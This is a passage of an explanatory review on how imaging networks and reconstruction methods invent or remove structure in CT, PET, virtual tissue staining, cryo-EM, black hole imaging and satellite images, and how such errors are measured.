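Other patient studies differ on how far doctors can lower the dose. Njølstad and colleagues cite a study by Jensen and others in which detection of 65 liver lesions no larger than 5 millimetres fell from 96.9 to 72.3 per cent when the dose fell from 34.9 to 12.2 mGy, even with a network processing the images. Qurashi describes a study of 296 patients by Lee and others in which readers detected malignant liver tumours about equally well with 67 per cent less radiation and a denoising network. If that study included many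 larger tumours, overall detection could have held steady even if the smallest ones became harder to see.

Ratings of image quality cannot show whether a network has removed lesions or invented anatomy. In another study that Qurashi describes, chest images that a network produced from scans using 81 per cent less radiation scored 4.40 for quality, against 4.30 for standard images. But the participants were healthy people having check-ups, so the study, like the MRI trials on volunteers, could not test whether lesions were lost. CT images can also contain invented anatomy, such as the false bowel loops that Granstedt and colleagues found after fourfold super-resolution.

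### Hot spots in nuclear medicine

In positron emission tomography (PET), the patient receives a radioactive tracer, and the scanner counts the gamma rays resulting from its decay. Many PET scans use a glucose-like tracer that collects in tissue consuming a lot of sugar, including many tumours. Single-photon emission computed tomography (SPECT) uses other tracers, for example to show blood flow in the heart. A smaller dose of tracer or a shorter scan produces fewer counts.

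Chance clusters become much more common when counts are low. Suppose a full scan records an average of 100 counts from each small region of healthy tissue. The probability that a region exceeds this average by 40 per cent or more is less than 1 in 10,000. With a quarter of the counts, it is about 3.4 per cent, so roughly 34 of every 1,000 healthy regions would look like hot spots. A denoising network has to distinguish these from real hot spots, and if its training images often had lesions in the liver, it may turn a chance cluster there into a sharp lesion.

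The DREAM report, a 2026 position paper by Xia and colleagues, collects examples of false structure. One network that denoised PET scans added false lesions, and another that denoised SPECT scans of the heart created false signs of poor blood flow. The report does not estimate how often this happens.

Other examples come from attenuation correction. The body absorbs some of the gamma rays, so tissue deep inside it looks less active than it is. Scanners usually correct for this with a CT scan that shows how much each part of the body absorbs. Some networks instead estimate the corrected image from the uncorrected one, without a CT scan. In the DREAM report, one such network created a false abnormality in a brain image, and another overestimated the amount of tracer in the heart, which hid an area of poor blood flow. The second error seems closer to what the report calls an "illusion" than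 to a hallucination.

Some networks go further and generate a PET image from an MRI scan. In one example, the synthetic image showed too much glucose uptake in the temporoparietal region of the brain. Alzheimer's disease typically lowers uptake there, so the error could hide the disease. MRI mainly shows anatomy, and tissue function can change before anatomy does. Two patients may therefore have nearly identical MRI scans but different PET scans, and the network cannot determine which PET scan belongs to which patient. Granstedt and colleagues advise against generating CT from PET for the same reason.

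Xia and colleagues think these translations are better suited to supporting tasks, such as estimating a CT scan from MRI for attenuation correction. An error in the estimated CT can still distort the PET image, but the scanner has at least measured the tracer.

### What the DREAM report recommends

Xia and colleagues attribute hallucinations to the data, the learning process and the network's design. In the data, they blame distribution shift and noise. Many networks can fit the training data equally well yet give different results for a new patient. A network may also fail to recognise features that matter for a diagnosis or, if it accepts text instructions, follow a poor one.

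For the data, the paper recommends setting clear limits on what each product is for and training on scans from more varied scanners and patients. In one example, a PET denoiser trained on scans from three institutions produced fewer false details than one trained on scans from a single institution. If a tracer is rare, engineers can adapt an existing network, as one group did with only three scans.

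Another recommendation is to average the outputs of several networks. One group averaged the outputs of three diffusion models that had processed the body from different directions, and got better results than with one model. Averaging weakens false details that appear in only one output, but not those that all the networks share because they learned from similar images. It can also weaken a real lesion that appears in only some of the outputs.

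The paper also suggests giving networks additional information. For example, researchers improved a network that turns MRI into PET by adding the patient's age, cognitive test scores and biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. This may make the synthetic scan more accurate, but the scan then depends partly on the test scores. A doctor who saw poor scores and a matching synthetic scan might mistake them for two independent pieces of evidence for the disease.

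Xia and colleagues want experts to look for the remaining errors by marking each suspected hallucination with a box, describing it briefly and rating its severity. They recommend collecting these cases in a shared dataset, which nuclear medicine did not yet have, and reporting errors found in clinical use. They also propose using measured hallucination rates to set a minimum dose for each denoising product. That limit should also account for missed lesions, which their definition of hallucination excludes and which were the main problem in the liver CT study.

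### How matching a collection of images adds and removes tumours

An early experiment showed that the mix of training images can determine whether a translated scan shows a tumour. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to turn FLAIR images of the brain into T1 images. FLAIR and T1 are types of MRI scan that show tissue with different contrast. They used simulated scans from a public collection, half of them with tumours.

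One of their methods was CycleGAN, which does not need FLAIR and T1 images of the same patient. Its generator tries to minimise

−log D(F(a)) + |G(F(a)) − a|

Here a is a FLAIR image, F turns it into a T1 image and G turns the result back into FLAIR. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the T1 image is real. The first term rewards outputs that look like the T1 training images. The second penalises any difference between the original FLAIR image and G's reconstruction of it.

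The first term also rewards the network for matching how often tumours occur. Suppose 50 of 100 FLAIR images show a tumour, but 80 per cent of the T1 training images do. To match that rate, the network has to add tumours to at least 30 healthy brains. If none of the T1 training images show a tumour, any tumour in an output image identifies the image as generated, so the network learns to remove every tumour.

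The round trip should discourage such changes, because G would have to restore any tumour that F removed. But F can hide the information G needs in the T1 image, as a pattern too faint for people to notice. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021) notes that CycleGAN learned to hide features in this way. Even equal shares of tumours would not guarantee a correct translation. A network that added a tumour to every healthy brain and removed every real tumour would still produce the right share, and G could learn to reverse the swap.

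Cohen, Luck and Honari varied the share of tumour images among the T1 training images from 0 to 100 per cent in 11 steps. At each step, they trained a GAN on matched pairs, a network without a discriminator and a CycleGAN. They then used a separate classifier to detect tumours in translations of 300 test images. It detected more tumours in CycleGAN's translations as the share of tumour images in training rose. The paired GAN's results were more stable, though its pixel errors still varied with the training mix.

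The network without a discriminator had the least bias. It learned to minimise pixel errors on matched pairs and failed clearly only when its training images contained no tumours. When every training image had a tumour, it could still translate healthy brains, probably because those images also contained plenty of healthy tissue.

The experiment showed that a translated image can look realistic because the network has changed the diagnosis. It does not measure how often a hospital's software would add false tumours, because the researchers called their most extreme case a caricature and the classifier was only 80 per cent accurate. The researchers advised doctors not to interpret such images directly without a way to verify the translation.

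### Colouring tissue without dye

Engineers still use CycleGAN, now often with extra constraints, to imitate the dyes that pathologists apply to tissue. The usual dyes are haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colour cell nuclei blue or purple and most other material pink. In virtual staining, a microscope images an undyed slice, often by its natural fluorescence, and a network predicts how the slice would look when dyed. This saves laboratory work and leaves the tissue available for other tests.

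Some virtual staining errors, such as blurred patches or strange colours, are obvious, but others look like normal tissue. A false dividing cell could make a tumour seem more aggressive, and false or missing immune cells could affect the choice of treatment. *Accelerating Cancer Histopathology Workflows with Chemical Imaging and Machine Learning* reports that a virtual stain reproduced glands and other important signs of prostate cancer, but that the level of inflammation did not always match the real stain.

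Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*, built a program called AQuA to find bad virtual stains without a dyed slide for comparison. It works as follows:

1. The staining network under test turns the measured fluorescence image into a virtual H&E image.
2. A second network estimates from this H&E image what the fluorescence image would have been.
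3. A well-trained staining network colours the estimate, and the process repeats until there are five H&E images.
4. Several classifiers examine the sequence, and the program accepts or rejects the original image according to their average score.

Errors tend to build up with each round, which makes a bad image easier to recognise. The classifiers were less accurate without the repeated rounds.

Huang and colleagues stopped training some staining networks early to obtain bad images. They labelled images from these networks unacceptable and those from fully trained networks acceptable. AQuA correctly labelled 99.8 per cent of about 2,100 kidney images and 97.8 per cent of about 2,400 lung images. It also rejected images from networks that had failed because they were trained on too few examples.

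These figures are less impressive than they look, because the kidney images came from only three patients and the lung images from one. The images were also labelled by the network that made them, so one from a fully trained network would count as acceptable even if it contained an invented tumour cell. AQuA's accuracy therefore shows that it can recognise images from a poor network, but not that it can find a rare false detail in an image from a good one. Hospitals would presumably use only good networks, so they most need to catch these rare errors.

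Huang and colleagues also compared AQuA with three pathologists on 127 kidney images, 66 from good networks and 61 from poor ones. AQuA labelled all of them correctly. The pathologists approved 98.5 per cent of the good images but also some of the bad ones, including images with missing nuclei. The researchers had asked them to rate staining quality, and the pathologists had no dyed slide to show them what was missing. The researchers call AQuA's performance superhuman, but the comparison is better evidence that experts cannot see realistic errors than that AQuA judges tissue better than they do.

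In one lung transplant case, the real stain showed many immune cells, a sign that the body was rejecting the lung. A poor network produced a convincing image that was missing many of those cells, which could have led a pathologist to conclude that there was no rejection. AQuA flagged the network as poor, and an image from a good network led to the same diagnosis as the real stain.

Unlike the pathologists, AQuA also wrongly accepted a lung image that consisted almost entirely of red blood cells, which were rare in its training data. When the researchers adapted it to find faults in real dyed slides from 49 sites, its accuracy was 87.6 per cent. That was a different task, but the result suggests that findings from a few patients at one university may not hold elsewhere.

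### How far the patient's measurements constrain each image

A useful test is whether two patients with the same measurements could have different correct images, and whether more measurements of the same kind would tell them apart.

| Image | What the instrument measured | What the network has to infer | Would more of the same data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-dose CT | X-ray absorption, with extra noise | Which faint differences are real | Yes |
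| Low-count PET | Tracer activity, with few counts | Which hot spots are real | Yes |
| PET corrected without CT | Tracer activity, weakened by the body | How much the body absorbed | Partly |
| Virtual H&E | Fluorescence of the same tissue | How the tissue would take up the dyes | Partly |
| PET generated from MRI | Mainly anatomy | Tracer activity | Very little |

Virtual H&E has a firmer basis than PET generated from MRI, because the microscope has recorded the same cells that the dyes would colour. But some virtual stains require a larger inference. *Attention-guided and MIL-constrained CycleGAN for high-fidelity virtual p16 and Ki-67 staining* describes a method that uses ordinary H&E slides to predict where the proteins p16 and Ki-67 would appear, although H&E does not measure either protein directly. The paper presents the method as a complement to real protein stains, not a replacement.

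The images also differ in how well software can check them. In CT and PET, software can use a forward model based on the scanner's physics to test whether an image is consistent with the measured data. *Optical digital twins for disease prevention, diagnosis, therapy, and intervention* calls for similar checks in virtual staining, but there the step from dyed tissue back to fluorescence usually relies on another trained network, which can also make errors.

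An additional measurement can remove some of the guesswork. *Dual-Modal Autofluorescence Microscopy for CycleGAN-Based H&E-like Image Generation in Liver Tissue* combines the tissue's natural fluorescence with the signal from DAPI, a fluorescent dye that binds to DNA. The DAPI signal shows roughly where the nuclei are, so the network doesn't have to infer their positions from the rest of the tissue.

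## False structure in microscopy, astronomy and satellite images

A radiologist usually looks for diseases that many earlier patients have had, so engineers can try to include examples in the training images. But a scientist may be looking for something nobody has seen before, such as an unknown structure inside a cell. No training set contains it, so a learned prior will tend to replace it with something familiar. An image can still support a discovery if the features it depends on came from the measurements and not from the prior.

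### Restoring dim fluorescence images

Biologists attach fluorescent molecules to parts of a cell, illuminate the cell and photograph the glow. Strong light gives a clear picture but bleaches the molecules and can damage living cells. Dim light does less harm, but the image is noisier because it is made from fewer photons, as in low-dose CT. With a sixtieth of the light, the noise is nearly eight times as strong relative to the signal.

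In 2018 Weigert and colleagues published content-aware restoration, a method in which a network learns to remove this noise. Researchers photograph the same samples in dim and bright light, then train the network to turn the dim images into the bright ones. They can then film living cells in dim light and have the network restore each frame. Belthangady and Royer (2019), in *Applications, Promises, and Pitfalls of Deep Learning for Fluorescence Image Reconstruction*, reported that the method maintained image quality with 60 times less light and outperformed older denoising programs.

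Belthangady and Royer also called hallucination the most serious problem in using networks for discovery. To illustrate this, they degraded a picture of the Old English word "Witenagemot" and had a U-Net trained on different characters restore it.

| Training images | Restored word |
|---|---|
| Three-letter pieces of common English words, but not this word | Correct |
| English without the letters a and e | Wrong where those letters occur |
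| 6,000 Chinese characters | Invented characters |
| Half Chinese, half Latin characters | Mostly recovered, but with traces of Chinese characters on letters such as m |

The network had learned individual letters, so it could restore a word that was not in its training images. Similarly, a network trained on images of a cell's filaments might correctly show them in a new arrangement, but it would probably misrepresent a new kind of filament. Unlike in the experiment, biologists do not know in advance whether a cell contains a structure missing from the training images. Training on a wider range of images helps, but irrelevant images can cause errors of their own, such as the traces of Chinese characters on the m.

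Networks often restore each frame of a film separately, so errors that look convincing in a single frame may become obvious when the film plays. Belthangady and Royer also recommended checking that the output is consistent with the measured data and confirming any discovery with separate experiments.

In 2021 the journal *Nature Methods* published two comments on the subject, *The promise and peril of deep learning in microscopy*, by Hoffman, Slavitt and Fitzpatrick, and *Avoiding a replication crisis in deep-learning-based bioimage analysis*. The second discussed how researchers could validate results from networks whose ease of use made misuse more likely.

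### Einstein from noise

Software can produce false structures even without a neural network. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), researchers freeze many copies of a molecule and photograph them with an electron beam. The images are extremely noisy, so software finds the copies, aligns them and combines them into a three-dimensional map. It often aligns each copy by comparing it with a template, an image of what the researchers expect to see.

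Nikolaus Grigorieff's group tested what happens when the images contain no molecule. They generated 1,000 images of pure noise, rotated and shifted each one to match a portrait of Albert Einstein as closely as possible, and averaged them. The average was a blurred picture of Einstein. In 2013 Richard Henderson, a pioneer of cryo-EM, used the name "Einstein from noise" in a warning about this kind of error.

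A template with only two pixels, (1, −1), shows how the error arises. Suppose each noise image is a pair of random numbers with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The software swaps the two numbers whenever that improves the match with the template, so the larger number always ends up on the left. The average of many images would approach (0, 0) without the swaps, but instead it approaches (0.56, −0.56), which has the same pattern as the template.

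More data makes this false result look more certain. With 10,000 noise images, each value would typically be within about 0.01 of its limit. If the software aligned all the images with the same template, splitting the set in half and comparing the results would not expose the error, because both halves would show the same pattern.

Each of the waves that make up an image has a strength and a phase, which is the position of its crests. For larger images, Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024) proved in *Einstein from Noise* that the phases in the average converge to the template's phases, with a squared error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of noise images. The strengths need not converge to the template's, so the average is not an exact copy, but it resembles Einstein because phases largely determine where edges and outlines appear. The proof assumes a standard kind of random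 noise, but they also showed that the average remains positively correlated with the template for other kinds.

Real cryo-EM images usually contain some signal as well as noise, but a weak signal hardly changes the result. Suppose every two-pixel image contains a real pattern of strength 0.1, either (0.1, −0.1) or the reverse. After alignment, the average is about (0.570, −0.570), compared with (0.564, −0.564) for pure noise, so nearly all of the apparent pattern still comes from the template. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified alignment problem with rotations. If the template is complex enough, a signal of strength η changes the pure-noise average only by order η², so halving a weak signal cuts its effect to about a quarter.

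Researchers have argued over whether this happened with a molecule from HIV. In 2013 one group published a three-dimensional structure of it in the journal *PNAS*, and four further papers there debated whether the group's images contained the molecule or only noise. Balanov and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how to validate such structures.

*Structure from Noise* (2025) documents a related error at an earlier stage, when the software picks out the copies of the molecule. The researchers ran a template-based picking program on simulated microscope images of pure noise. The program selected the patches most like its templates, and this selection alone created a false structure, before any alignment. In the two-pixel example, suppose the software never swaps the numbers but keeps only pairs in which the left one exceeds the right by at least 2. About 8 per cent of noise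 pairs pass, and their average is (1.32, −1.32), more than twice as strong as the pattern from alignment.

### Networks that sharpen molecular maps

Learned processing of cryo-EM maps raises a similar risk, which depends on when the network is used. The program Blush applies its network while the reconstruction software is still building the map. That software repeatedly aligns the particle images to a provisional map and calculates a better one, and Blush removes noise from the map between rounds. If Blush adds a false detail, the next round may align noise to that detail and strengthen it, as happens with Einstein's portrait. *CryoFM* (2024) reports that Blush can introduce hallucinated details in lower-resolution maps.

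Blush denoises two maps, each made from half of the images. Researchers normally compare these half-maps to judge which details are reliable. If the network adds the same false detail to both, their agreement is no longer evidence that the detail came from the molecule.

Other networks process the finished map. DeepEMhancer was trained on experimental maps paired with sharpened versions, while EMReady's targets were maps calculated from atomic models. These programs cannot affect the alignment, and researchers can still compare their output with the original map. But EMReady's training targets contain only what scientists had already built into their models, so it may treat an unfamiliar feature as noise.

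Ligands, the small molecules bound to a protein, are a particular concern because a drug designer may care more about the ligand than about the protein. *Machine learning approaches to cryoEM density modification* found that learned methods affect ligands and proteins differently, so a network that makes the protein clearer may not do the same for the ligand. The study advises researchers to consider the method's possible bias when interpreting any modified map.

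### The ring around M87's black hole

In April 2017 the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT), a network of radio telescopes, observed the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87 from five sites. Each pair of telescopes measures one wave pattern in the image at a time, much as an MRI scanner samples k-space. Five sites give only ten pairs. Each pair measures more patterns as the Earth rotates, but most remain unmeasured, so very different images could fit the data.

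To guard against seeing a ring because it expected one, the EHT collaboration first divided its imaging specialists into four teams that worked without seeing one another's results. Some teams used CLEAN, a long-established method that builds an image from point sources, and others used handwritten priors that favour properties such as smoothness and compactness. All four teams obtained a ring.

The collaboration then tested its software on simulated observations of known sources. The sources included a ring, a crescent, a disc, a pair of blobs and simulated black holes (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*). A setting that put a hole in the middle of the disc would fail this test. Settings that could recover a disc or two blobs would be unlikely to produce a ring from the M87 data unless the data supported one.

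These precautions do not remove every shared assumption. All the teams used the same data, and several methods favoured smooth images. Doboszewski and Elder point out that theory predicts a sharp drop in brightness at the inner edge of the ring, so even a preference for smoothness may not be neutral.

The measurements also provide direct evidence for the ring's size. As the distance between telescopes grows, the signal from a ring fades to a minimum, then rises again. Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues (2023), in *The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO*, give the diameter of a very thin ring as

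d ≈ 42 × (3.75 / b) microarcseconds

where b is the telescope separation at the first minimum, in billions of wavelengths. The M87 data have their minimum near 3.75, which gives a diameter of about 42 microarcseconds. The ring's thickness is much less certain because it depends on the signal at separations above about 5 billion wavelengths, where the EHT had few measurements. With the older methods, the thickness depended mainly on how strongly the software applied its priors, so the collaboration reported only that it was no more than about half the diameter.

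### PRIMO and the circularity objection

Astronomers have since used learned priors, too. Networks can add false detail when they remove blur from telescope images, as *CHEM* (2025) illustrates. PRIMO, which Medeiros and colleagues applied to the 2017 M87 data, is a learned method without a neural network. It works as follows:

1. Researchers simulate hot gas around black holes and make 30,720 images from the simulations.
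2. The software finds a set of basic patterns that can be added together in different amounts to approximate those images.
3. It searches for the amounts of 20 patterns, and the overall size and rotation, that best reproduce the telescope data.

The patterns link coarse structure to fine structure. If the simulations with a certain coarse shape nearly always have a thin ring, PRIMO will add a thin ring when it finds that shape in the data. Its image of M87 has a ring 41.5 microarcseconds in diameter and 9.6 microarcseconds thick. The thickness is about 23 per cent of the diameter, less than half of the earlier limit.

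*Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I* (2022) had already tested the method on simulated observations, where it recovered the main features without significantly biasing the ring's size. But these tests cannot show how the method would perform if real black holes differ from the simulations.

Critics can object that PRIMO is circular. Doboszewski and Elder note that the training simulations assumed a black hole mass of 6.5 billion suns. That value came partly from the EHT's 2019 analysis of the same data, although it agreed with a measurement based on the motion of stars, but not with one based on gas. The simulations also assumed that current theories of gravity and hot gas are correct, so an image that resembles the simulations is weak evidence for those theories.

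Medeiros and colleagues reply that earlier methods had found a ring without assuming one. They add that PRIMO can enlarge or shrink its patterns to fit the data, so the assumed mass does not determine the ring's size, and that it can reconstruct simulated black holes whose spin differs from the training value. In another test that Doboszewski and Elder describe, researchers trained PRIMO on compact patches of random noise instead of black holes. It could still reconstruct images of black holes, but it needed more patterns.

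The replies are convincing for the ring's diameter, which the minimum in the signal shows independently. They are weaker for its thickness, because the relevant measurements are sparse and the result depends more on the simulations. PRIMO also does not independently confirm the 2019 image, because it used the same data and built on the earlier result.

A faint extension below the ring in PRIMO's image shows how a learned prior can go beyond the data. Similar features are common in the simulations. The extension changes with the number of patterns, and its brightness varies among images that fit the data about equally well. Medeiros and colleagues say it may be real but "is not required by the data".

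The PRIMO team published a blurred version of the image alongside the sharp one. Doboszewski and Elder argue that scientists should not rely on any detail finer than the telescopes can resolve, because no independent method can check it. They suggest treating such details as bets on what future observations will show, which seems right for PRIMO's thin ring.

There is more reason for caution with Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. The EHT collaboration compared simulations with 11 of its observed properties, such as its size and how quickly its brightness varies. Six simulations passed at first, but each failed at least one test after longer runs, so none matched all 11 properties. A prior learned from these simulations would therefore start from images known to be wrong in some respect, and nobody yet knows which assumption is at fault.

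The collaboration made its own images of Sagittarius A* without such a prior. It produced many images with four methods and grouped them by appearance. Three groups showed a ring and one did not. The evidence strongly favours a ring, but the fourth group shows readers an alternative that a single image would have hidden.

### Sharpening Sentinel-2 images

The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the Earth's land surface with pixels 10 metres wide in their sharpest colour bands. Super-resolution to 2.5 metres replaces each of these pixels with a 4-by-4 grid of smaller ones. If a bright roof covers a quarter of an original pixel and the rest is dark ground, the roof could occupy any 4 of the 16 small pixels, which allows 1,820 arrangements. Most of these would not look like a roof, and neighbouring pixels rule out others, but the network still has to choose among those that remain.

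Some scientific uses depend much less on the prior than others. If the output is data-consistent, the total brightness of each original pixel stays the same, so changing the prior should hardly affect an estimate of how green a large field is, but a count of the trees in that field could depend almost entirely on the prior.

In 2024 Aybar and colleagues published OpenSR-test, a benchmark that pairs Sentinel-2 images with sharper images of the same places from other satellites or aircraft. *DiffFuSR* (2025), which used the benchmark to test a diffusion method, describes its three groups of scores:

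- Consistency scores compare the original image with the sharpened one after shrinking it back to 10-metre pixels.
- Synthesis scores measure how much fine structure the method has added.
- Correctness scores use the sharper reference image to separate improvement, omission and hallucination.

Suppose a reference image shows ten trees that the original image is too coarse to separate. A method that returns a smooth green patch omits all ten but invents none. Another method draws ten trees, four of them in the right places, so it makes four improvements but omits six real trees and invents six false ones. The benchmark also distinguishes improvements, omissions and inventions, but it scores differences between images instead of counting trees. A single error score could rate the two outputs about equally, although a forester would count no trees in the first and ten, the correct total, in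 the second.

The reference images come from other sensors, and even well-aligned pictures can differ because a car moved or a farmer harvested a crop between the two shots. The benchmark could count some of these real changes as errors by the network. It also covers only certain places, including cities and farmland in Spain, so good scores may not carry over to other landscapes.

Most users have no sharper reference image for the place they are studying. In 2025 Donike and colleagues addressed this problem with a diffusion model that produces several sharpened versions of the same Sentinel-2 image. They mapped how much each pixel varies between versions. If a path appears in only three of ten versions, the map marks that area as doubtful.

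The uncertainty map helps find details that vary between the model's versions of an image, but it cannot show that the stable details are correct. Iagaru and colleagues, who tried their own checking method on the same 10-to-2.5-metre problem, warn that such maps can present hallucinations as high-confidence features. A model trained only on towns with rectangular roofs might draw rectangles in every version of a village of round houses, and the map would not flag the error.

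## Measuring hallucinations when the true image is known

Suppose a network adds a false lesion, 10 by 10 pixels in size, to a CT image of 512 by 512 pixels. The lesion covers 100 of the 262,144 pixels, or 0.04 per cent. If it is 30 HU brighter than the true tissue, each of its pixels adds 900 to the total squared error, and the mean squared error of the whole image rises by

100 × 900 / 262,144 ≈ 0.34

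If ordinary errors have a typical size of 10 HU, the mean squared error is 100 without the false lesion and 100.34 with it. Raising the ordinary errors to 10.02 HU would have the same effect. A network that cut them by 1 per cent, to 9.9 HU, could add five such lesions and still score better than one with 10 HU errors and no false lesions.

Researchers often report the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where higher is better. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculate how much a local error changes it:

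change in PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1)) decibels

Here f is the lesion's share of the image, and r is the mean squared error inside the lesion divided by the mean squared error elsewhere. For the false CT lesion, r is 10 and the PSNR changes by 0.015 decibels. In Mai and colleagues' example, erasing a small stroke about 6 millimetres across changes the PSNR of a whole brain scan by about 0.03 decibels, even if r is 100. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the PSNR of one network's brain images in *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, and the standard deviation between images was at least ten times that change.

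Scoring only the affected region avoids this dilution. Iagaru and colleagues measured the error in their false handwritten digits only where the false digit differed from the true one. The hallucinated digits then had much larger errors than the accurate ones. But this works only after someone has found the false detail.

### Hallucination maps

Subtracting the true image from the output shows where the output is wrong, but not whether the prior, the noise or a mistake in the forward model is to blame. Bhadra and colleagues split the error to help separate these causes. They need the matrix A, the measurements y, the true image x and the network's output x̂. They first calculate A⁺y, an image that uses the measurements but no prior and contains nothing in the null space. Their two maps are

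measured part: A⁺Ax̂ − A⁺y

null-space part: (I − A⁺A)(x̂ − x)

A⁺A keeps the measured part of an image, and I − A⁺A keeps the rest, which is the null-space part. Bhadra and colleagues set the null-space hallucination map to zero wherever the reconstructed image has no null-space part, so an image made without a prior never counts as hallucinated on this map.

With the same two-pixel sensor, a true pair of (10, 30) gives a reading of 20. If the network outputs (10, 50), its measured part is (30, 30) instead of (20, 20), so the measured map is (10, 10). Its null-space part is (−20, 20) instead of (−10, 10), so the null-space map is (−10, 10). The two maps add up to the total error of (0, 20). If the network outputs (0, 40), which matches the reading, the measured map is (0, 0) and the whole error appears in the null-space map. Only the null-space map requires the true image to calculate.

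The null-space map of a real scan is full of small differences, so Bhadra and colleagues reduced it to a few regions. They smoothed the map, kept the brightest 5 per cent of pixels and discarded regions of fewer than 100 pixels. They did not claim these settings were the best. Because the percentage is fixed, even a nearly perfect image has candidate regions, so the flagged area is not a hallucination rate. The size limit could also remove a small lesion from the map.

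They tested the maps on simulated MRI scans with threefold acceleration, using a U-Net trained on 2,500 adult brain images and two methods that used no training images. In one adult scan, all three methods produced the same false structure. It appeared in the ordinary error map but not in the null-space map, because it came from a disturbance the researchers had added to the measurements. Inside the flagged regions, the U-Net's median SSIM was 0.84 for adults, against 0.71 and 0.73 for the other methods. For children from a study of epilepsy surgery, it was 0.75, against 0.73 and 0.76, so the U-Net's advantage had disappeared.

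The main obstacle is that the maps require A. Commercial MRI scanners do not export the raw data and coil sensitivities needed to calculate it, according to Mai and colleagues. Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024) also object in *Hallucination Index* that denoising has no null space, so the null-space map stays blank whatever false structure the network adds. The measured map does change, but it mixes that structure with the noise that the network correctly removed.

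### The Hallucination Index

Tivnan and colleagues compare groups of images instead. They take one true image, simulate many noisy measurements of it and run the network on each. They then make a reference group by adding noise directly to the true image, with the same strength and texture as the noise left in the network's outputs. If p is the distribution of the outputs and q is the distribution of the reference group, the index is the Hellinger distance between them:

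H = √(1 − ∫√(p(x̂) q(x̂)) dx̂)

The index is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose a pixel has a true value of 100 and both distributions are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 10. The index is then 0 if the network's outputs average 100, and 0.63 if they average 120. For whole images, Tivnan and colleagues treat both distributions as bell-shaped and calculate the index from their averages and noise patterns.

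A test of the index used electron microscope images of neurons, with 64 noisy measurements of each image and a diffusion model to remove the noise. Better measurements lowered both the index and the mean squared error. More denoising steps lowered the squared error but raised the index, so choosing the number of steps by squared error alone would have led to the most denoising and the highest index.

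When a network aims to produce noise-free images, the reference group contains only the true image, and any deviation from it gives an index of 1. An image that is very slightly too bright therefore scores the same as one with a false tumour. Tivnan and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that 1 is the right value, because any remaining variation comes from the network and not from noise. Even so, the index cannot help anyone choose between two such networks.

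The index also doesn't show where the error is. *CHEM* classes it among the measures that score an entire model. In *DREAM*, the first version of their report on nuclear medicine, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) add that nobody knows what value would be clinically unacceptable. They recommend calculating the index for smaller patches and suggest giving more weight to organs where a false hot spot would do the most harm.

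### Scanning Fourier ring correlation

FDA researchers have developed a measure that shows where an output departs from the reference image. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, divide both images into small patches and compare each pair at one level of detail at a time. On a grid laid out like k-space, waves of similar fineness form a ring around the centre. For each ring q, the agreement between the patches is

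FRC(q) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²)

F₁ and F₂ represent the waves in the two patches as complex numbers, which record both strength and phase. The asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and the sums include every wave in the ring. Suppose a ring has two waves, with values of 3 and 4 in the reference patch. If the output's values are 4 and 3, the correlation is 24/25, or 0.96. If the output's second wave is also shifted by half a wavelength, its value becomes −3 and the correlation falls to 0.

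The correlation usually starts near 1 for coarse waves and falls as the waves get finer. The software finds the frequency at which the correlation drops below a set level, which was 0.5 for CT, and flags the patch if that frequency is at or below a threshold. The finest waves are mostly noise and rarely match, so too high a threshold would flag nearly every patch.

To set the threshold, experts mark known hallucinations in a few images. If the marked patches have drop-off frequencies c₁ to cₖ, then

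threshold = max(c₁, …, cₖ) + ε

where ε is a very small number, so the software flags every marked patch.

In the main test, a GAN enlarged CT images fourfold. It turned one continuous loop of bowel into two and added a bright spot that looked like plaque. Both resembled real anatomy, and the errors became clear only beside the full-resolution image. After consulting an FDA medical officer, the researchers marked plaque-like spots, indentations and distorted shapes in five images. They used these marks to set a threshold of 0.35 waves per millimetre, then relaxed it to 0.33, about a third of the highest frequency the pixels can represent. The software then also flagged kinds of error that nobody had marked, including false folds of bowel and a patch of fat that the GAN had darkened until it looked like air. That error could affect a diagnosis because radiologists look for air in unexpected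 places.

The GAN was trained on smooth CT images, and the researchers tested it on smooth and sharper versions of 188 images. They also tested a second GAN and several MRI methods.

| Image | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth CT, simple enlargement | 33.9 | 0.904 | 36.8% |
| Smooth CT, first GAN | 36.7 | 0.945 | 3.7% |
| Smooth CT, second GAN | 39.9 | 0.970 | 4.2% |
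| Sharp CT, simple enlargement | 32.9 | 0.818 | 39.0% |
| Sharp CT, first GAN | 33.7 | 0.860 | 6.5% |
| Sharp CT, second GAN | 36.1 | 0.878 | 7.5% |
| MRI, full scan | 30.5 | 0.96 | 1.0% |
| MRI, twofold, no prior | 29.2 | 0.95 | 11.2% |
| MRI, threefold, no prior | 27.7 | 0.92 | 30.6% |
| MRI, threefold, U-Net | 28.2 | 0.93 | 21.9% |
| MRI, threefold, handwritten prior | 28.1 | 0.93 | 21.4% |

For both GANs, the share of flagged patches was nearly 80 per cent higher on the sharp images, which differed from the training data. The second GAN had better PSNR and SSIM than the first but slightly more flagged patches, although Kc and colleagues say false alarms may explain the difference.

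The reported hallucination rate is the share of patches the software flagged, which includes other failures. On smooth images, the software flagged ten times as many patches from simple enlargement as from the first GAN, even though enlargement only interpolates between pixels and invents no anatomy. Blur, like invented detail, makes the fine waves disagree with the reference. A flagged patch may therefore only be blurred, though a patch with a high correlation is probably faithful at that level of detail.

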